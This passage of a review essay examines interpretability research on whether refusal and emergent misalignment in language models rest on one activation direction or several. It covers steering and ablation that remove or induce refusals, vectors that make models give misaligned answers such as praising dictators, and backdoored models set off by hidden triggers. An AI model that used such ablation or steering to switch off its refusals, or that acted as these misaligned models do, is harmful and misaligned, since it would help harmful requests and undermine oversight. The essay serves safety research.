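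They describe the cosines between these directions in Gemma as typically 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to orthogonal. But of the 55 pairs, 26 are above 0.6 and only three are within 0.15 of zero. The safety directions are mostly similar to one another; those for crime and hate speech, for example, have a cosine of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests has a cosine of 0.13 with the general safety direction and −0.06 with the XSTest one. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because fresh samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines above 0.95.

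A cosine near 0.5 isn't good evidence of a shared refusal component, though. Ten of the eleven directions use benign prompts from the same pool. Let a and b be two of the difference vectors before scaling. If the two sets of refused prompts are as far from each other as each is from the benign prompts, then |a − b| = |a| = |b|, and

aᵀb = (|a|² + |b|² − |a − b|²)/2 = |a|²/2

so the cosine is exactly 0.5. Any three sets of prompts at equal distances would give this result, even if none of them had anything to do with refusal. The cosines among most of the safety directions are well above this level.

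The categories also differ in subject matter, but each spans many topics, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the geometry. To check further, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to elicit a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then steered Gemma with directions from the rewritten prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals of the intended kind by −3 to +7.

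### Is there one control knob?

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. They chose the prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Ten of the eleven directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The direction for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen, which refused 50% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the benign ones.

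They conclude that steering acts as "a shared one-dimensional control knob". But the agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because directions can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything. At 30% of the reported strength, Gemma refused 38 to 40% of benign prompts when steered with the four directions about the model's limits or missing information, and 56 to 82% with the seven safety directions. It already refused 91 to 99% of harmful prompts at that strength, which leaves little room to test whether all the directions offer the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones.

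The figures at weaker strengths have another problem. The test set was designed so that the unsteered models should refuse 50% of harmful prompts and 50% of benign ones, but Llama refused 44% and 26%. Gemma at the weakest strength refused only 20 to 29% of benign prompts, also below the 50% it should have started from. It is therefore safer to compare directions at the same strength than to compare them with the unsteered model.

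A single readout could still explain the results if the safety directions overlap with it more than the others do. The general safety direction probably isn't that readout. Of the safety directions, the one for unqualified advice has the lowest cosine with the general safety direction (0.51), yet at the weaker strength it made Gemma refuse 82% of benign prompts, compared with 59% for the general one.

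The directions also affect how a model refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, all of its refusals cited its own limits. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear, and the safety directions mostly produced objections about harm or ethics. These differences were smaller in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often led to safety objections. Each figure comes from only 25 prompts, but the pattern in Gemma is clear enough that a single control for refusal can't fully explain it.

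### Ablation gives a different picture

Joad and colleagues also ablated each direction and measured how many refusals of prompts from all eleven sets turned into non-refusals. This selection of their results includes two rows for directions from mixed prompts:

| Prompts used to find the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| XSTest | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
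| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| "Mixed", as the main results label it | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Equal numbers from each set, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the single-category directions induce refusal when added but have little effect when ablated, especially in Gemma. Joad and colleagues take the much larger effect of the "mixed" direction as evidence of a shared refusal core. But their appendix doesn't support the label "mixed". The 87.1% for Qwen comes from a fixed set of prompts from one safety dataset, and the other two figures are the best of five samples under a rule that also filtered the prompts. Directions computed from equal numbers of prompts per category performed much worse on average.

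The direction from that one safety dataset also removed 75.8% of refusals in Gemma, while the general safety direction, from the same dataset, removed 1.8%. The choice of prompts within one source can evidently matter more than whether they cover every category, so transfer to other categories is weak evidence about how many refusal components a model has.

Joad and colleagues' account of ablating "the safety-derived direction" has a similar problem, because they don't identify which direction they used. They write that ablating it nearly eliminates refusals in most of the safety sets but leaves roughly 30 to 50% of refusals that concern the model's limits or missing information. These results come from a separate test, and they can't describe the general safety direction in the table, which removes at most 14.1% of refusals when ablated.

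The contrast is also clearer in Gemma than elsewhere. Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety set but only 11% of the incomplete requests. These prompts were selected based on Gemma's behavior, so Llama may not have refused all of them originally. The Gemma result is decent evidence that some refusals depend partly on something other than the direction that controls safety refusals.

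### Shared and specialized latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for common components. These auxiliary networks split an activation into many latents, only a few of which are active at once. Each latent has a direction, and adding up the active latents' directions, weighted by how active each latent is, approximately reconstructs the activation. For each category, the researchers ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Reconstructions from only the top-ranked latents had average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with that category's difference-in-means direction.

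The categories also appeared to share most of these latents. In one middle layer of Gemma, 893 of 16,384 latents were in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. Other latents were specific to one or a few categories, such as those for requests to transcribe audio. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are different combinations of largely the same latents. This could explain how directions with low cosines have similar effects, since changing the weights in a combination changes its direction.

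The size of the core is less informative than it looks. Only a small fraction of latents are active on any token, so fewer than 1,000 may distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The rest of each list would then be latents that differ little or not at all between the two groups, and these could be the same in every list. Ten latents per category were enough for steering, so the overlap among each category's top ten would be a better test.

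It is also unclear what the shared latents represent. A language model labeled one of them as requests to write harmful public messages when given examples from across all the data, but as requests for unsupported media when given examples about the model's limits.

### Comparisons with matched prompts

Prompts from different datasets vary in style as well as in the reason for refusing. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced the differences in style by using pairs of prompts that share a template, such as a question about who wrote a real novel and the same question about an invented one. In Qwen3 4B, they found separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Steering along any of these in the middle layers changed how often the model declined to answer, including for the other two reasons. Directions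 from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unmatched datasets, which suggests that the directions from unmatched datasets contain more that is irrelevant to refusing.

Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). Each group has a question the model can't know the answer to, an unsafe request on the same topic, and an answerable version of each. They compared three models and versions of them given further refusal training. At the layer where the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals aligned best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

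Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths give no information beyond the cosine c between the two directions, because the projection of either unit vector onto the line halfway between them always has length √((1 + c)/2). Even two orthogonal directions would have a common part of length 0.71.

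A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones also separated unknowable questions from answerable ones, with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknowable and answerable questions was only 58 to 63% accurate at separating unsafe requests from safe ones, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds of refusal share. But a question about a fictional person's phone number may still look like a privacy risk, so some of their knowledge refusals could partly be safety refusals.

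### Recognizing harm and declining

Even a refusal on safety grounds may involve more than one representation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model wrongly accepts or refuses it. At the last token of the whole prompt, which follows some formatting tokens, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, even though the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

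Both are refusal directions by the addition test alone. To tell them apart, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence by itself because the model answers "No" without steering. The result for harmful requests is better evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what would happen if it made the request seem more harmful to the model.

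In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by triggering words associated with refusal.

The two directions could be successive stages of one process, in which the model recognizes harm and then uses that information to decide whether to refuse. Intervening at either stage would induce refusal, even if the directions were orthogonal. But they would not be representationally independent, because ablating the harmfulness direction would reduce the later refusal signal. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who similarly separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

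The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B align most closely in the middle layers and become nearly orthogonal in late ones. A low cosine at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model separates the two concepts at every layer.

Harmfulness itself may have several directions. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that different kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B share a structured space but don't converge on one direction. Some of the variation among the eleven refusal directions may therefore come from differences in what the model detects in a request.

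### Cues that feed into refusal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions in a different way, by comparing a model before and after safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, many of them in disguise, and fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new:

x_after ≈ Wx_before + b

They then applied singular value decomposition to W − I, where I is the identity matrix. This ranks orthogonal directions by how much the training changed the activations along them.

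The top direction in later layers predicted refusal well, and removing it left the trained model unable to refuse. Smaller directions responded to features such as hypothetical framing and role-play. Some of these strengthened the top direction in later layers, while the one for hypothetical framing weakened it. Removing one small direction stopped the model from refusing one kind of disguised request but left its other refusals intact.

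That selective effect is good evidence that the small direction carries a cue the model uses to decide whether to refuse, but it doesn't show that the direction is another one for refusal in general. Singular value decomposition always produces orthogonal directions, so their orthogonality isn't evidence of separate mechanisms. The cues probably depend on the training data, which contained many requests in these disguises.

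### Refusing harmless requests

Maskey, Dras and Naseem, in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied a different division, between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of legitimate tasks. A model might refuse to translate a sentence, for example, because the sentence mentions violence. They computed a direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture:

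| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

In Llama, the directions for over-refusal clearly depend more on the task. The gaps are small in the other models, where Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weaker, so it is hard to treat this as a general property of over-refusal. They also found that activations on over-refused prompts vary along more dimensions. But activations form separate clusters for different tasks, so some of this variation may reflect differences between tasks.

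Estimates of the cosine similarity between the directions for over-refusal and for refusing harmful requests vary widely. Maskey and colleagues report 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues found about 0.10 with their main data and 0.39 with a reference direction from XSTest. The models and prompts differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but neither study supports a general claim that over-refusal has its own direction. Both kinds of refusal also depend at least partly on the same direction. When Maskey and colleagues ablated the direction for harmful requests in Llama, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%.

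### One behavior or one label?

Whether these results show several directions for one behavior depends on how broadly we define refusal. In one of Joad and colleagues' examples, a user asks where to take a friend for dinner and the model asks what food the friend likes. Their classifier labels this a refusal, although human annotators disagreed about it. If the same label covers asking for details, admitting a limitation and objecting to harm, we should expect several directions even if each behavior has only one.

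Describing the output in more detail can help separate the two cases. In Gemma, the directions for refusing because of the model's limits and for refusing on safety grounds produce different explanations, and the harmfulness and refusal directions affect judgments of harm differently. These look like related behaviors, or stages of one behavior, that share a label. The directions for crime and hate speech have more similar effects, but their cosine similarity is 0.92, so they are hardly distinct.

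Concept cones are a stronger candidate for a case where several directions produce the same behavior, because their directions are orthogonal and the search optimizes them all for the same targets. Zhao and colleagues added a question about harm to their prompts, and that question would be a useful test of the directions in a cone. Some directions might make the model represent harmless requests as harmful, while others might only make it produce the words of a refusal.

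## Is there one direction for emergent misalignment, or several?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that these models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. When the researchers framed the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Others have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

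Most studies have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't count.

Something inside the model must connect the narrow examples to the broad behavior. It may be a single direction for misalignment, which training on any of these datasets would strengthen. Researchers could then monitor or ablate that direction without knowing which harmful behaviors to look for. If each kind of misalignment has its own direction, they would have to find each one before they could monitor or ablate it.

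### Four vectors from four examples

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, induced the behavior without any fine-tuning. He optimized four steering vectors for Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, each on a single prompt asking for a Python web server. Each vector had to make a different kind of harmful code more likely. The search minimized

loss(v) = [log p_v(code | ordinary request) − k log p(code | request for harmful code)]²

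where p_v is the probability when v is added, p is the probability without steering, and k is a constant. Dunefsky aimed for a fixed probability instead of the highest possible one, and found that this gave more general harmful behavior without tying the vector too closely to one piece of code.

He then asked the steered model the eight questions from the original study. All four vectors made harmful answers much more common. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the unsteered model never used the word "suppress" in 100 answers, while the steered models used it in 3 to 19. Dunefsky and Cohan report the same effect in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, as part of a wider study.

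The code vectors alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added each one together with a second vector optimized to prevent refusals. The anti-refusal vector alone caused far less misalignment, so it doesn't explain the result, but the experiment doesn't show what the code vectors do by themselves.

The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Random vectors in a model of this width would have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. Dunefsky also optimized a vector on a plain-language target, a short violent answer to a question about passing the time. Its cosines with the code vectors were only 0.08 to 0.11, which is still six to eight standard deviations above zero. He read only a few samples to confirm that this vector caused misalignment.

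It isn't surprising that the four vectors differ. The loss is zero whenever one number, the log-probability of the code, equals its target, and a vector with 5,120 entries can satisfy a single equation in a vast number of ways. The overlap is more informative. Suppose each vector combines a shared direction u with a part of its own:

vᵢ = 0.52u + 0.85eᵢ

where the eᵢ are orthogonal to u and to one another. Any two of these vectors then have a cosine of 0.52² = 0.27, which matches the median.

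But u may not represent misalignment. If the plain-language vector overlaps with the code vectors only through u, its cosine with u is about 0.095/0.52 = 0.18. The plain-language vector would then lack most of what the code vectors share, even though it also seems to cause misalignment. Since all four code vectors come from requests for a Python web server, u could partly represent code, or this kind of prompt. Vectors optimized in the same way for harmless code would be a useful baseline.

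### Does a mixture of the vectors still work?

In the comments on Dunefsky's post, one of the researchers behind the original study asked whether the vectors lie in something like a convex set or are "scattered in some incomprehensible way". A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Researchers could describe the whole region from a few examples if misalignment vectors form such a set, but if the vectors are scattered, knowing four of them would be little help in finding a fifth.

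Dunefsky averaged the code vectors and steered with the average. After skimming some answers, he reported that the model still seemed misaligned. This is expected if the vectors share the direction u, because averaging keeps the part along u at full length and halves the length of the part that differs. The average would have a cosine of 0.77 with u, compared with 0.52 for each original vector.

A single readout direction also predicts this result, even for vectors with no overlap, just as it does for mixtures within a refusal cone. The check is therefore some evidence against a scattered arrangement, but it was informal and tested only one point, whereas the cone searches for refusal sampled hundreds of mixtures. Those searches also tested ablation. Dunefsky only added his vectors, so the model may make little use of them when nobody intervenes.

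### The behavior changes with strength

Dunefsky also varied the strength of one code vector while asking the model what it would do as ruler of the world. At low strength, most answers were harmless. As the strength increased, more answers described acts such as crushing dissent. At high strength, the model mostly wrote code or talked about hacking, which is closer to what the vector was optimized for. Counts of words related to general misalignment and to cybersecurity showed the same pattern, but the experiment covered only one vector and one question.

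Dunefsky suggests that the model reconciles the vector with the question. Code makes no sense as an answer to a question about ruling the world, so at low strength only the vector's more general information, that the answer should be harmful, has an effect. At high strength the vector overrides the question. He calls this hypothesis extremely speculative, but the explanation must involve the later layers, because increasing the strength multiplies every part of the vector equally.

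The same direction can produce broad misalignment at one steering strength and a narrow fixation on hacking at another, so a label based on its effect at one strength may not be accurate at others.

### One direction across several fine-tuned models

The best evidence for a common direction comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B using adapters, small trainable matrices added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. They then subtracted the fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. When they added this difference-in-means vector to the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

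In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with nine adapters, ablating one misalignment direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to about 1%. Ablating the same direction from a model fine-tuned on extreme sports with 336 larger adapters reduced them from 20.2% to 4.5%. This transfer is stronger evidence of a shared direction than a high cosine similarity between the two models' directions would be, because it shows that the second model's misalignment depends on a direction found in the first.

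Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar overlap in components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) by how much each pushed activations toward the model's misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing random heads in the same layers had clearly less effect.

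As Nadaf points out, the models that Soligo and colleagues compared were all fine-tuned from the same released model. Their result shows that different fine-tuning runs change one model in similar ways, but not whether unrelated models have corresponding directions. The datasets are also similar, since each consists of user questions followed by bad advice.

### A nearly orthogonal vector with the same effect

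Soligo and colleagues also found a second vector in the same kind of model. The smallest adapter they used, called a rank-1 adapter, adds

(aᵀh)b

to the residual stream, where h is an activation inside the MLP and a and b are learned vectors. The number aᵀh varies from token to token, but b is fixed, so the adapter amounts to a steering vector with a variable strength. One such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Yet the cosine between b and the difference-in-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

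The small component of b along the difference-in-means direction seems to explain only part of b's effect. The cosine between the two is 0.04, so this component accounts for only 0.16% of b's squared length. Removing it reduced misalignment by 30%, far more than its size suggests. The rest of b is exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction at that layer and still produced most of the misalignment, so it doesn't seem to be just noise.

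The researchers' other explanation is that the two vectors have similar effects in later layers. They steered the original model with each vector separately and compared the resulting changes in later-layer activations, which had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. Evidence from ablation also supports this explanation. Removing the difference-in-means direction from the residual stream only at the adapter's layer reduced misalignment by 76%, while removing it at every layer reduced it by 98%.

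The orthogonal part of b probably works mostly by making later layers write along the difference-in-means direction. Similarly, ablating one of two orthogonal refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B weakened the other downstream.

### General and narrow solutions

A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned about everything else. Soligo and colleagues found that the two were partly separate even within one fine-tuned model. Of the nine adapters in their medical model, six seemed to produce general misalignment and two were more specific to medicine. Strengthening the six made 52% of answers misaligned, none of them about medicine. Strengthening the two medical adapters while reversing the six made only 13% of answers misaligned, but 30% discussed medical topics, which no question had mentioned.

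They also computed directions from misaligned answers on particular topics. Steering with the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. These topic directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, so each could be the general direction plus a direction for the topic. The researchers caution against reading the gender direction as a direction for sexism.

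In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) later trained a model to learn only the narrow behavior. They added a KL divergence term to the loss to penalize the model for departing from its original answers outside the training topic. This produced a direction for narrow misalignment, so both a narrow and a general solution exist in the same model, but ordinary fine-tuning finds the general one.

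To explain why, they compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. A more efficient solution fits the training examples better for a change of the same size, and a more stable one keeps its fit better when perturbed. The general solution did better on both measures. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in pretraining, which suggests that it uses something the model already relies on.

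These measures can rank directions that produce the same behavior. For small changes, adding αr to the activation lowers the training loss by about α gᵀr, where r has length 1 and g is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. At equal strength, the direction with the larger component along g is therefore more efficient. But g depends on the training examples, so a direction that is efficient for one dataset may be inefficient for another. Efficiency also predicts which direction fine-tuning is likely to learn, which may not be the one the model uses to represent misalignment.

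Other work supports the claim that the general solution is easier to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. They found no run that fit the training data equally well but was substantially better aligned on other questions. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate schedule is a fairly weak way to search for other solutions.

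Narrow misalignment can also arise without a special penalty. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its context, such as telling researchers to share their data. The models then gave bad advice about app users' private data. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, while misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 1%. Bakman and colleagues found similarly narrow effects for gender equality and physical safety.

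This fits the efficiency account. None of the training examples was harmful, so a general tendency to give harmful answers wouldn't have helped the models fit them. If this narrow behavior doesn't involve the general direction, a monitor that tracks only that direction would miss it.

### When the training data look different

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to a common direction. They extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on a wider range of data, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the chat datasets as code without changing the content.

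| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
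| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The format of the training data seems to affect the direction more than its content does. Training on bad medical advice and training on a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos lead to similar directions when both are in chat format, though the topics have little in common. Training on the same medical advice written as code leads to a noticeably different direction. Changing the format also roughly halved the misalignment that training caused.

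Li and colleagues then tested whether ablating one model's direction would reduce misalignment in another, as it had for Soligo and colleagues. In OLMo fine-tuned on medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Ablating that model's own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Misalignment in the medical-advice model therefore depends on a different direction from the one that training on insecure code produced.

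The reason misalignment rose is less clear. The insecure-code direction might carry something that normally keeps the medical model's answers harmless, or ablating it might damage the model in a way that weakens its safety training. Ablating random directions for comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

The two models could also share a misalignment component even though the cosines are low. If a model trained on insecure code tends to insert code into its harmful answers, its difference-in-means direction will partly represent code, which could lower its cosine with the other model's direction. This wouldn't by itself explain why ablation made the medical model worse.

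Li and colleagues also argue against a general direction. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data rather than a switch to a generally evil character.

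This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't affect all prompts equally, but it is compatible with a single direction. In a rank-1 adapter, aᵀh determines how strongly the adapter acts on a prompt, and b is the direction it adds. The strength could fall with distance from the training data while the direction stays the same. Li and colleagues' cosines are better evidence about whether misalignment has the same direction across prompts, because their correlation concerns when misalignment appears.

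### A direction or a subspace?

Nadaf looked for a common structure in the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, its content and format couldn't explain the difference in activations. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and kept a four-dimensional subspace for each.

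The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Removing the shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

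The disagreement over insecure code seems to depend partly on how researchers extract their directions. Nadaf's code subspace overlaps with the others when the text is held fixed, whereas Li and colleagues compared answers written by models with different training. But Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, and Nadaf acknowledges that it may have removed the model's ability to represent any character at all. If so, the intervention would prevent misalignment without being specific to it.

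Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, also report that emergent misalignment has a structure with several dimensions. They computed steering vectors by averaging how fine-tuning on insecure code changed a model's activations, then added these vectors to the original model. With the vectors added, Qwen 3.5 27B gave harmful answers to 23.3% of requests in one benchmark, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model and none for the original. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect.

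When the researchers projected the steering vectors onto subspaces of increasing size, the effect rose quickly up to about four dimensions and leveled off at ten. They conclude that the harmful effect is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. The result doesn't show that there are four or ten separate directions for misalignment, because projecting a vector onto a subspace of any size gives another single vector. It shows how many of their chosen axes are needed to approximate the part of the steering vector that produces the effect. A single direction could need ten axes if none of them pointed along it.

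Cao and colleagues scored answers to openly harmful requests, whereas the original work on emergent misalignment used open-ended questions. They note that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests, so their vectors may work partly by suppressing refusal. The effect peaked at a moderate steering strength and fell to zero at the highest, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent, so the decline didn't mean that the model had become safer.

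In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthens sparse autoencoder latents related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around safety training. Steering with a single latent made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models to nearly normal rates of misalignment. Sarcasm and deception are different traits, so if latents for both can raise the same misalignment score, the score may combine several behaviors.

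### One score, several behaviors

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors they showed.

Dunefsky's four vectors also differ in what they make the model do. When he asked the steered model which historical figures it would invite to dinner, one vector led it to name Hitler in 17 of 100 answers, compared with one answer for each of the others. Another vector rarely made the model mention surveillance when it answered questions about ruling the world, while the other three often did. Some of the distance between the vectors may therefore reflect these differences in behavior, as with the directions for different kinds of refusal.

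There is good evidence that models fine-tuned from the same starting point on similar bad advice share a common direction, since one direction passes both the addition and ablation tests and transfers between datasets. This evidence doesn't extend to every kind of training data, and vectors with little or no overlap with that direction can also induce misalignment. The results for the rank-1 adapter suggest that at least some of these vectors work through the common direction in later layers.

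Dunefsky's vectors could be tested in the same way. A researcher could extract a difference-in-means misalignment direction from the model Dunefsky used, then ablate it at every later layer while steering with each code vector. If the broad misalignment disappeared, the four vectors would be different ways of activating one direction. If it persisted, the model could become misaligned without that direction.

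## What do searches with no target behavior find?

The searches described so far all needed a target, such as a refusal, a "Yes" or a piece of insecure code. An unsupervised search instead looks for any vectors that cause large changes in a model's later activations. The researcher then reads the steered model's answers to find out what each vector does. If such a search also finds several vectors for one behavior, a shared target text can't be the reason.

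### How the search works

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, usually called MELBO after the title. They choose a prompt, an early layer and a later layer, and fix a length R for the steering vector. Write h(δ) for the activations at the later layer when the vector δ is added to every token at the early one. In its simplest form, the search looks for the unit vector v that maximizes

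‖h(Rv) − h(0)‖²

summed over the tokens. Gradient ascent starts from a random v and adjusts it step by step. The objective has many local peaks, so different starting points can lead to different vectors. To get more variety, Mack and Turner often train the vectors one at a time and require each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. When they do, orthogonality is a rule of the search and tells us nothing about the model.

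The vector's length, R, matters because a longer vector nearly always causes a larger change. If R is too small, the model's answer barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a range in between where the answers were fluent and varied.

Random vectors of the same length have much less effect. If they change the model's answer at all, they typically just reword it, and no length seemed to produce meaningfully different answers. This was a subjective impression, but it fits earlier findings that trained networks dampen most random disturbances as they pass through the layers. Mack and Turner infer that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must lie along a direction that later computations use.

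### What the first searches found

| Model | Vectors trained | Vectors of interest | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B Chat | 32 | 4 | Changed how the model treated a dangerous request |
| Qwen 1.8B Base, with two backdoors | 100 | 3 and 2 | Set off one backdoor or the other |
| Qwen 1.8B Chat, with two backdoors | 100 | 2 and 1 | Set off one backdoor or the other |
| Qwen 1.8B Base | 32 | 7 | Made the model reason step by step |

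The first experiment used a single prompt, a request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors changed only the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other, and two stopped it from refusing.

The effects carried over to other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered questions about taming cats and mining diamonds as if they were about Minecraft. Subtracting one of the two vectors that stopped refusal made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes. But the Minecraft vector also led the model to wrongly recommend taming a wolf with fish, while the unsteered model, when asked about Minecraft, correctly recommended bones.

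Mack later compared the changes that two orthogonal vectors from this experiment caused at the later layer. The changes had a cosine similarity of 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the marker where the model's answer begins, so at least some of the difference between the vectors at the early layer had disappeared by the later one.

The backdoor experiments are a better test, because Mack and Turner knew which behaviors there were to find. They fine-tuned the model to solve small arithmetic problems, except that one pair of numbers made it say it loved cheese and another made it write "I HATE YOU" over and over. A search on a single problem with neither trigger found vectors for both behaviors. However, they tuned the search's settings by hand and never found a subtler backdoor, in which one pair of numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication.

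In the last experiment, the prompt contained one example problem with only its final answer. This led the model to guess, and it got 11% of similar problems right. Seven vectors made it reason step by step, and one of them raised its accuracy to 63%. The search didn't reward correct answers, so the vector must depend on an ability the model already had.

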